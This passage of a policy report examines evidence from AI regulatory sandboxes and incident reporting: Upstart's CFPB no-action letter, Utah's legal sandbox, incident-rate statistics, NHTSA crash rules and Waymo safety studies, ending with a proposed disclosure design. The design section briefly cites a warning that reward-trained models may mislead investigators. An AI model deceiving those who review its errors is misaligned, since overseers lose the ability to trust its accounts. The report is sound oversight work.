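The FCA now expects to publish its evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late 2026. According to the terms, the evaluation will assess whether the scheme met its objectives, one of which is to understand how firms can reduce risks to consumers. Because there are only about fifteen tests, the FCA could describe every known incident and give the number of customers in each test without naming the firms.

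### What Upstart had to report

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected much more data about one AI lender, Upstart. Upstart uses software to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, based on education and employment history as well as ordinary credit records. In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first "no-action letter" to Upstart. According to the CFPB, the letter meant that its staff did not currently intend to recommend action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending.

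In return, Upstart reported to the Bureau every quarter. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) listed three risks to consumers. Its model might unjustifiably reject more applicants from legally protected groups, such as racial minorities, or charge them more. It might also misjudge who could repay, leaving some borrowers to pay too much and others with loans they could not afford. Upstart also ran a complaints programme, which it described as an early warning of discrimination or unfair treatment.

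The second letter, in November 2020, came with stricter conditions. Consumer Finance Monitor (2020) reports that Upstart had to follow a plan that required it to test its model regularly for accuracy and for unequal effects on different groups, and to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The plan also required Upstart to tell the Bureau about significant changes before making them, and to give it access to the code used to carry out the plan. The Bureau could therefore examine the system more closely than the FCA's terms guarantee for AI Live Testing. But the plan contained confidential information that the Bureau could not disclose, so the public depended on what the Bureau and Upstart chose to release.

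### Good results against a weak comparison

The Bureau released some results in 2019, with Upstart's agreement. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* explains that Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates that were 16% lower. Approvals were 23% to 29% higher in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The company found no disparities that required further analysis under its plan with the Bureau.

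These figures suggest that many people gained access to cheaper credit. However, Upstart ran the analyses itself, and the Bureau did not repeat them. The comparison also tested whether Upstart's model was less fair than a traditional one, not whether it treated groups equally. In a hypothetical example, a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. A new model that raises each group's approval rate by a quarter would approve 50% and 25%. The gap would widen from 20 percentage points to 25, and Black applicants would still be half as likely as white applicants to be approved.

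The Bureau's release also left out what happened to borrowers later. Upstart planned to check whether people in different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate, but the published results cover only approvals and interest rates. Those results count an extra approval as a benefit even if the borrower later defaults and ends up in debt collection. Upstart stated in its public 2020 application that its borrowers had recently defaulted no more often than the model predicted. This suggests that the model did not underestimate risk on average, but it could still have done so for some group of borrowers.

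### What an independent monitor found

The best outside evidence about Upstart came from testing done under a private agreement. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test Upstart's model and report publicly.

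In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, the monitor Relman Colfax found no statistical evidence that any single variable acted as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find that the model approved Black applicants at a meaningfully lower rate than white applicants. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some higher interest rates, but these differences were too small to trigger further review.

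This does not contradict the results the Bureau released, because the monitor compared groups with each other instead of comparing Upstart's model with a traditional one, and it tested a later version of the model. Relman Colfax explains in its second report that it did not adjust the rates for legitimate differences in creditworthiness, so a lower approval rate does not prove illegal discrimination. The monitor had often found gaps in approval rates in other lenders' models and treated them as a reason to look for a fairer model that would still meet the lender's needs.

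The monitor identified an alternative that would probably have worked while reducing the gap for Black applicants. But according to Relman Colfax, Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the same tests to its current and future models. Upstart had released nine major versions in its first six years, so even a careful outside check could be out of date by the time it was published.

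Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two disagreed about how accurate a fairer model had to be. For example, if tests put the existing model's accuracy at 80%, give or take two points, the monitor would treat a fairer model that scored 79% as comparable, because the difference is within the margin of uncertainty. Upstart argued that this approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate. Upstart says it proposed an alternative that it believed could substantially reduce the gap, and that the monitor did not validate this claim.

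The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that if lenders could reject any alternative model that scored slightly lower, they might rarely adopt a fairer one. The Bureau's condition that Upstart research such alternatives would then have led to a lot of testing but little change for borrowers.

### How the letter ended

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to examine them. Upstart instead asked to end the letter so that it could make the changes without waiting, and the CFPB terminated it that June. The letter would otherwise have run until late 2023.

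The duty to report changes in advance let the Bureau learn of the new variables before they affected borrowers. But the duty came from the letter, so Upstart could end it by giving up the letter. The Bureau then stopped receiving extra information about the model just as the model was about to change. It was again free to enforce the discrimination law, but it would have to detect any violation through ordinary supervision. A supervisor could prevent this loss of information by requiring a firm that leaves early to keep reporting for a year, or to finish the review of any change it has already announced.

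The Bureau's announcement also reported that Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans in 2021, worth $11.8 billion. The number of loans would help outsiders calculate how often borrowers defaulted or complained, but not how often the model unfairly rejected applicants, because a count of loans excludes the people it turned away. To calculate the rate of unfair rejections, outsiders would need the number of applicants in each group.

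Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) reports that the termination order also addressed the risk of the public misconstruing the letter. An applicant could easily take such a letter as official approval, even though the Bureau had said in 2019 that it was not endorsing Upstart. That mistake would make a gap in the published evidence more harmful, since customers may be less careful with a product they think the government has checked.

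The Bureau also ended an exemption for Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages. Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) reports that 96 organisations and individuals had criticised the exemption and asked the Bureau to regulate such products as credit. Critics could make that argument from the product's terms, but they would have needed data from the firm to find out how many workers had ended up short of money on payday.

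### Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah's legal services sandbox came closer than any of these programmes to publishing both harm and exposure. The Utah Supreme Court opened it in August 2020, separately from the state's later AI programme. It lets companies offer legal help in ways the usual rules forbid, for example through software or non-lawyer staff, or with non-lawyer investors. The court's innovation office regularly published the number of services companies had delivered and the number of complaints it judged to be related to harm.

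The office looked for three kinds of harm: a client getting an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buying an unnecessary or unsuitable service. These categories are more useful than the undefined "consumer harm" in the reporting rule that Utah's AI law contained until May 2026, because they describe how legal work usually goes wrong. They also let the office distinguish a client who lost a claim through bad advice from one who was annoyed by a slow website.

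The published totals covered tens of thousands of services, with thousands of services for every harm-related complaint. Readers could therefore calculate complaints per service, which they can't do from the FCA's review. The rate per client may be higher, because one client may use several services. For example, three complaints in 6,000 services is one per 2,000 services. If each client used four services, those three complaints came from 1,500 clients, or one per 500 clients.

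Critics object that clients may not recognise bad legal work. Suppose a debt collector sues a woman over a $3,000 debt that is too old to enforce. A legal chatbot negotiates the debt down to $1,800, and she thanks it for saving her $1,200, but she had a complete defence and didn't need to pay anything. This harm falls within the office's second category, but she won't complain because she doesn't know about it. Other mistakes take years to appear. If a will lacks a valid witness, the family may discover the problem only after the client has died.

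Supporters of the sandbox can fairly answer that traditional lawyers make such mistakes too, and that their clients are no better at spotting them. That is a good reason not to hold the sandbox to a higher standard than traditional lawyers meet, but complaints are still an unreliable count of harm in both groups. For a fair comparison, experienced lawyers could review random files from both without knowing who had done the work. Court records could add cases in which a judge rejected a document or ruled against a client who had missed a deadline.

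Outsiders also had to trust the office's decisions about which complaints involved harm. They could check its arithmetic, but if the woman had complained, they could not have told whether the office had dismissed her complaint as a disagreement over price. The office could have let outsiders check its decisions by publishing a short, anonymous summary of each complaint and the reason for its decision.

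### What a record without harm can mean

A test may end with no reported harm because nobody was harmed, or because many people were each harmed slightly. Suppose a pension adviser's software steers 500 customers, each with £40,000 in savings, into a fund whose annual fee is half a percentage point too high. In a six-month test, each customer loses about £100. The customers see their balances rise with the market and rate the software highly. The firm's final report describes satisfied customers and no complaints, and the regulator repeats this in its review. Every statement in both documents is true, but the customers have lost £50,000 between them and will keep losing money for as long as they stay in the fund.

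A single check of the fees would have found the problem, so it matters whether anyone made one. If a regulator reports "no complaints", readers learn only that customers did not object. They have much better evidence if it reports that an independent adviser reviewed 100 of the 500 recommendations and found none unsuitable, although they still need to estimate how many unsuitable ones the sample could have missed.

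Harm can also appear after a test ends. A borrower who took out a three-year loan during a six-month test may default long after the final report, and an invalid will can go unnoticed for decades. For such products, a final report that finds no harm covers only the harm that could have appeared by then. To detect later harm, the supervisor would have to follow the same customers for longer or look for early signs such as missed payments.

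Some records mention no harm because nobody published a figure for it. The FCA's 2017 review gives no number of complaints from the sandbox tests, so it is not evidence that the tests were safe or that they were dangerous. The FCA may have known of complaints and resolved them, or it may have received none.

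## What incident counts can and cannot show

A test may be too small to reveal harm, even when a supervisor searches hard for it. How much a clean record proves depends mainly on how often people used the system and what share of incidents they reported. Few sandboxes publish either number. Driverless cars provide the best public record for studying this problem, because American companies must report their crashes and one of them, Waymo, publishes its mileage.

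### From a count to a rate

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Suppose a chatbot that renews prescriptions sends five patients a harmful dose. The rate is 1 in 4,000 if it handled 20,000 renewals and 1 in 100 if it handled 500. A supervisor who knows only the count cannot tell whether the system is fairly safe or dangerous.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate per mile falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents nearly doubled, from roughly 540 to 1,010. The mileage is uncertain because the paper scaled it up from Waymo's figures using two estimates of the company's market share, 49% and 68%. Depending on which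 estimate is right, the 2025 rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 7 per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

Counts also mislead when used to compare companies. Tesla accounts for most crash reports on driver-assistance systems, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more deadly crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly on. Each deserves an investigation, but nobody can tell whether the system is more dangerous than an unaided driver without knowing how far people drove with it on.

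### What a test with no incidents can prove

Suppose the chatbot completes its 20,000 renewals without a single reported incident. Its true rate might be zero, or it might be low enough for the firm to have been lucky. If every renewal carries the same small chance of harm, *p*, and the renewals are independent, the chance of no incidents in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

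*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20,000 renewals, the upper bound is 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. If one incident had occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7 in 20,000, or 1 in 4,200.

The calculation assumes that every incident reaches the supervisor. If only a share *c* of them do, the supervisor sees incidents at the rate *c* × *p*, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*c* × *n*). If one incident in ten is reported, the same clean record only rules out rates above about 1 in 670, so as many as 30 patients might have been harmed. Reporting has been even lower in practice. In the 1990s, gene-therapy investigators properly reported fewer than 6% of serious events to the NIH.

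A supervisor can estimate the capture rate, the share of injuries a firm reports, by comparing the firm's reports with a second source. Suppose the firm reports 12 injuries, a search of hospital records finds 20, and 6 are on both lists. The firm reported 6 of the 20 injuries in the hospital records, or 30%. If its 12 reports are also 30% of all injuries, there were about 40 in total. This method works only if being on one list makes an injury no more or less likely to be on the other. Injuries for which patients never seek care are likely to be missing from both lists, in which case the true total is higher than 40.

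The renewals may not be independent either. If 1,000 patients each renewed twenty times, one patient's undetected kidney problem could make all twenty of that patient's renewals unsafe. In the worst case, the test then provides closer to 1,000 independent observations than 20,000, and the bound weakens to about 1 in 330 even if the supervisor hears of every incident.

The same arithmetic applies to the thresholds in Utah's real pilots. A group of medicines can leave Doctronic's first phase after 250 prescriptions. If physicians found no dangerous errors in those 250, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%. The newer pilots must show no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases, but the only relevant cases are patients who had a condition that should have stopped the system. If 15 patients in 300 had one and the system caught all 15, it might still miss up to 18% of such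 patients in future.

### How many uses it takes to notice a doubling

A state would usually want to know whether the chatbot is more dangerous than the clinicians it replaces, which takes far more data. Suppose clinicians cause a serious dosing injury once in 1,000 renewals and the chatbot causes two. The number of renewals needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

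Here *p₁* is 0.001 and *p₂* is 0.002. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). The first term is about 7.85, the square bracket is 0.002995, and the divisor is one millionth, so each group needs about 23,500 renewals, or about 47,000 in all.

With 20,000 renewals in each group, the hypothetical pilot would have a 73% chance of detecting the doubling, which is fairly close to the target. With 2,000 in each group, the chance drops to roughly one in eight. If only a tenth of injuries in both groups are reported to the supervisor, the study would need about 235,000 renewals in each group to reach the target.

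The injury count from a small sandbox cannot show that a product is as safe as ordinary care, but it can reveal a very dangerous one. If a chatbot injured one patient in 50, there would be a 99% chance of at least one injury in the first 250 renewals. Counting near misses also helps, because they are more common. If there were ten near misses for every injury and both doubled together, about 2,300 renewals in each group would be enough to detect the increase.

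Several sandboxes could pool their results to rule out lower incident rates. If ten states each saw no incidents in 2,000 renewals, each could rule out only rates above about 1 in 670. Together, with 20,000 renewals, they could rule out rates above about 1 in 6,700. To combine their figures, they would need to publish how many uses they had, agree on what counts as a use and an incident, and look for harm with similar effort.

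Pooling can also hide a bad product. If nine of the ten chatbots were harmless and the tenth injured four patients in 2,000, the pooled rate would be 1 in 5,000, but patients using the tenth would face a risk of 1 in 500. The states should therefore publish each product's figures beside the total.

### How a correct rate can mislead

Software updates split the recorded cases among different versions of a system. If the chatbot's developer replaced the model once a month for two years, each version would handle only about 830 renewals, and finding no incidents with the latest version would rule out only rates above about 1 in 280. Pooling the versions makes sense if the updates were trivial, which someone has to check.

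An AI system can look safer than it is if it handles mostly easier cases. Doctronic's system referred 28% of cases to a physician in its first five months, which is sensible but leaves the AI with the easier patients. Suppose that clinicians injure 1 in 2,000 simple patients and 1 in 200 complicated ones, and that 28% of their patients are complicated. Their overall rate is about 1 in 570. A chatbot that takes only simple patients and injures 1 in 1,000 looks safer than the clinicians, although it injures simple patients at twice their rate.

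The choice of comparison group matters just as much. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles in four cities, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers there. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the national figure at about 2.1, which would shrink Waymo's advantage to 39%. The 68% figure is fairer, though a reader couldn't tell that from the rates alone. The national figure includes motorways, where Waymo carried no passengers without a driver at the time, and it counts a collision between two cars once, while the city figures count each car involved.

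### What American companies must report about crashes

The crash reports come from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Only companies that NHTSA has named must report, and there were 106 in 2026.

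The deadline starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. Notice counts whether or not the company has verified it, so investigating slowly doesn't delay the deadline. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe what the 2025 amendment changed.

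| Event | Earlier order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update within 10 | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved in the crash | 5 days if struck |
| Driverless system, car towed away | 5 days | 5 days |
| Driver assistance, car towed away, nothing more serious | 5 days | No report |
| Minor crash of a driverless system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car struck something or was the only vehicle |
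| Month without crashes | Report confirming there were none | No report |

NHTSA argues that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, even though its follow-up often began several days later. Ending that deadline seems a reasonable saving. The change in the last row of the table matters more for statistics, because when a company files nothing, outsiders can no longer tell whether it had no crashes that month or failed to report them. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, said the agency should have strengthened the programme instead of scaling back its requirements.

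The changes also distort the trend in reported crashes. If another driver bumped a driverless car at a red light and caused $400 of damage, the crash would have appeared in the data in May 2025 but not in July. Part of any fall in reported crashes since then comes from the new rules, so comparing raw counts from before and after overstates any improvement in the cars.

### What companies may hide

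NHTSA publishes the reports every month but lets companies request confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are the items a researcher most needs. Outsiders need the version to tell whether an update made the cars safer. Without the written account, it is hard to tell whether a driverless car hit a cyclist or the cyclist hit the car.

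The accounts have limits even when they are public, because the companies write them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the accounts and checked its answers against the boxes that companies tick on the same form. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model reached that conclusion from the text in only 7 of them. When the form named a police agency, the account often didn't mention the police. Cruise's report on the crash in which its car dragged a woman shows how much an omission can matter, though the crash was still counted.

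The tick boxes can also mislead. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. NHTSA says companies have also confused driver assistance with full automation.

### The missing miles

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Several organisations asked for changes to the order this year. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA declined to add mileage or near misses to the reporting requirements. It said the order was designed to give early warning of safety defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency could ask for mileage during an investigation.

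That defence is fair for finding defects, because one crash in which a car fails to detect a child can justify a recall, however many miles the fleet has driven. The argument about burden is weaker. NHTSA expects 67 developers and operators of automated driving systems to file reports. If each also filed a mileage figure every month, and each filing took two hours, as a crash report does, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%, to the 19,208 hours the agency already expects. NHTSA could include mileage when it turns the order into a permanent regulation, as it plans to do. A separate rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget would identify measures for tracking safety outcomes.

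California went further than the federal government by including the miles each company drove under its test permit in its yearly reports on safety drivers' takeovers. But those reports left out miles driven under a permit for commercial service, so they missed a company's growing mileage just as it began to carry the public in large numbers. The number of takeovers was also a poor measure of safety, because a company could reduce it by testing on easier roads.

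Jang examined the mix of crashes instead of their rate to avoid needing mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash too often, because a fleet could have twice as many crashes of every type and keep the same mix.

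### Driverless cars and human drivers

Only Waymo has published enough mileage for a full comparison of rates. Waymo researchers led by Kusano compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used liability claims instead of crash reports. The most important outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024.

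| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes; any reported injury | 55% lower; 80% lower | Waymo |
| Swiss Re study, 2024 | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage; for injury | 88% lower; 92% lower | Swiss Re and Waymo |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Eleven types of crash | Largest reduction at intersections | Waymo |
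| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% lower | IIHS |

All four favour Waymo, but they are not independent, because they largely cover the same cars on the same streets. Teoh and colleagues also took their mileage figures from Waymo. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a higher figure from the company, but that figure concerns serious crashes and so does not conflict with the 68%.

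The hardest part of the IIHS study was making the companies' crash reports comparable with data on human drivers. Companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, while drivers fail to report around half of all crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes on private property and cases in which a human was driving. They then read the remaining 736 accounts and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22% of them, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. The human drivers had 900,509 crashes over 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

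These judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 such crashes in 50 million miles, instead of the 64 recorded. For its true rate to be that high, the researchers would have had to overlook almost 140 crashes, or Waymo would have had to claim 50 million miles after driving only 16 million. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. If the crashes were independent, a count of 64 would be compatible with a true reduction of between about 60% and 76%.

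The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo crash rates that are 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller gap may reflect inconsistent standards for what drivers report to the police. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

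Empty driverless cars reduce the number of injuries, but this is no evidence that a passenger is safer in one. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but about half the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes that Jang compared, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human drivers, 28% of those involving driverless cars, and 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28% to empty cars.

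The human drivers in these studies include drunk people and people in old cars with few safety features. The Swiss Re study therefore added a comparison with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, and Waymo's advantage shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injury. An insurance trade association says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

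The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, and the IIHS study covers less than a third of them, all on software from 2024 or earlier. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every account unsustainable as fleets grow. The results don't apply to Cruise or Zoox, because neither published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Cruise had 50 crashes that met or might have met the reporting standard, and Zoox had 10.

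Even 50 million miles are too few to show whether driverless cars kill fewer people. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in their data, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes of 6 per 100 million miles. The United States has between 1.1 and 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive more than 200 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

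## A disclosure design that would produce safety evidence

Most sandbox records lack figures for exposure and for the share of incidents that firms report. A supervisor can obtain both by requiring them as a condition of the exemption. Most published proposals for AI incident reporting address a harder problem, because they cover a whole economy or the companies that build the most advanced models. A sandbox supervisor deals with far fewer firms, all of which have asked for relief from a rule, so it can demand more of each and read everything they send.

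The supervisor still has to decide whether to use the reports to learn from mistakes, to punish them, or both. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, few systems manage both, so the usual solution is to run separate ones. A sandbox can do this on a small scale by sending reports of serious harm to the supervisor, who can impose penalties, and reports of near misses to an independent reviewer without that power.

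### Before the first user

The firm should register the test publicly before anyone uses the system. The entry would list the system's name and version, the waived rule, the test dates and the maximum number of users. It would also list the harms the firm foresees, how the firm will detect each one, and how many serious events will pause the test. For the hypothetical prescription chatbot, the harms might include wrong doses, missed drug interactions and late refills. Outsiders could later check whether the firm looked for the harms it had named.

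A closed register, like the EU's for real-world tests outside sandboxes, would protect a start-up's plans from competitors. But if a firm quietly abandoned a test after an injury, outsiders couldn't tell that a report was missing. A public entry with a confidential technical annex would let them see that the test took place, while still protecting most of what a competitor could use. As in drug trials, the firm must report a harm even if it predicted it.

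The supervisor should also appoint the reviewer at this stage. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that are not apparent when a company files its report. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Both proposals concern what happens after an event, but a test on real people also needs somebody who can stop it before another event occurs.

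A separate reviewer, such as a doctor working with a statistician, should be able to pause the test immediately. The supervisor could restart it, but only after publishing its reasons. The supervisor already has the legal power to do the reviewer's job and knows the test. But it also approved the test, which gives it a motive to avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on it, as regulators sometimes do.

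The firm should neither choose the reviewer nor pay them directly. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab that calls for strong standards on conflicts of interest. The paper also warns that models trained on rewards (reinforcement learning) have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. The reviewer should therefore work from logs and pharmacy records and never rely on the chatbot's own explanation of a wrong dose.

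### Which events to report

The published proposals disagree most about near misses. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. It argues that broad criteria discourage participation and overwhelm agencies with poor data. CSET's researchers would require reports of all incidents and near misses, and GovAI would also require reports of near misses.

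Gailmard and colleagues have the better argument for a national system, but a narrow reporting duty would produce very little evidence in a small sandbox. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If the chatbot's errors followed the same pattern, 100 wrong doses would cause at most one severe injury, so a supervisor told only about severe injuries might receive no reports.

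Voluntary reports are unlikely to provide enough safety evidence. NASA's confidential scheme for aviation has received more than two million reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined NASA's similar scheme for railways. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so few of them may join a voluntary scheme either. A sandbox can make near-miss reports compulsory while promising not to punish the errors they describe.

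| Event | Example from the invented test | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or life-threatening harm | Internal bleed after a doubled dose | 24 hours | Supervisor and reviewer | Case summary after 90 days |
| Other serious harm | Hospital stay after a fall on the wrong sedative | 72 hours | Supervisor and reviewer | Case summary after 90 days |
| Lesser harm | A few days of bruising | Monthly log | Supervisor and reviewer | Quarterly counts |
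| Near miss that could have killed | Pharmacist corrects a tenfold dose | 72 hours | Reviewer | Quarterly counts and a description of the fault |
| Other near miss, or a fault found in testing | Outdated list of drug interactions | Monthly log | Reviewer | Quarterly counts |

The reviewer would pass a near miss to the supervisor only if the fault still put people at serious risk. The promise of no penalty would cover the error itself, but not hiding it or refusing to fix it.

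Each category needs a definition that a firm cannot easily evade. When American rules did not make clear which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. For health products, "admitted to hospital" is harder to evade than "seriously harmed".

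The supervisor also needs a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The simplest answer is to record both the number of harmful events and the number of faults that caused them. If one programming fault doubles the dose for forty patients, the database should show forty events and one fault. The event count measures the damage, and engineers need the fault count to know how much there is to fix.

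Some events matter beyond the state or country that granted the exemption. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and proposed a framework. Sandbox supervisors could start with a rule that if a serious event involves a model another supervisor is also testing, they tell that supervisor the same day.

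### The deadline and the duty to look

The deadline should start when anyone working for the firm, including a contractor, receives information suggesting harm, whether or not they have confirmed it. Gailmard and colleagues cite two laws with 72-hour limits of this kind, one for cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure and one for leaks of personal data in Europe. A duty to look for harm can keep firms from gaining time by staying ignorant. Unlike the SANDBOX Act's deadline, it would not penalise them for harm they could not yet have known about.

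Under that duty, the firm would set a target for how long harm may go unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues suggest setting such targets for average detection times and escalating, for example to an external audit, when a company misses them. The chatbot's firm might promise to learn of any hospital admission within 30 days by messaging patients and arranging a monthly search of hospital records. If a search found an admission from 70 days earlier, the firm would still have its full reporting period, but the reviewer would examine why it had missed its target.

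Automated monitoring alone will not meet such a target. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Those incidents were technical failures in data centres, where engineers watch closely. A bleed in a patient's home would be harder for a monitor to detect. GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution for AI agents that act on other companies' systems, which would help investigators establish whose agent caused the damage.

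### Reports from outside the firm

Organisations that use the product should also have to report harm, and affected people should be able to report it. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product reported them to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A pharmacy or clinic may therefore hear of harm before the firm or the supervisor does. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see what happens when others run it.

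Requiring only the firm to report would be simpler and would produce fewer duplicates. But the supervisor needs some duplicates to estimate the capture rate, and duplicates often add detail. In an American database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and extra information on another 7%.

The system cannot rely on the public alone to report harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named contributors had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, which anyone can add to. Most injured people have never heard of such databases. In a sandbox, every prescription label, loan offer or other output of the test should show the test's number and one contact address for reporting harm. The supervisor would then forward each report to the right agency. Once the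 firm learns of an injury, it should also have to tell the injured person that an AI system was involved.

### Exposure every month

Gailmard and colleagues list the need for usage data among the problems they leave unsolved. The template from Sidhu and colleagues includes the number of people an incident affected, but not the number who used the system safely. That figure doesn't belong on a form about a single incident, so firms need to report it separately.

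Each month, the firm should report the number of uses and users, the number of cases it referred to a human, and how many uses each version handled. It should file even if nothing went wrong, so that no one mistakes a missing report for a month without incidents. Outsiders could not compare products if regulators requested usage data only during investigations, as NHTSA prefers. The firm must define a "use" when it registers the test. Otherwise it could switch from counting renewals to counting chat messages, which would lower its reported rate of harm without making the product safer.

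### One form and one database

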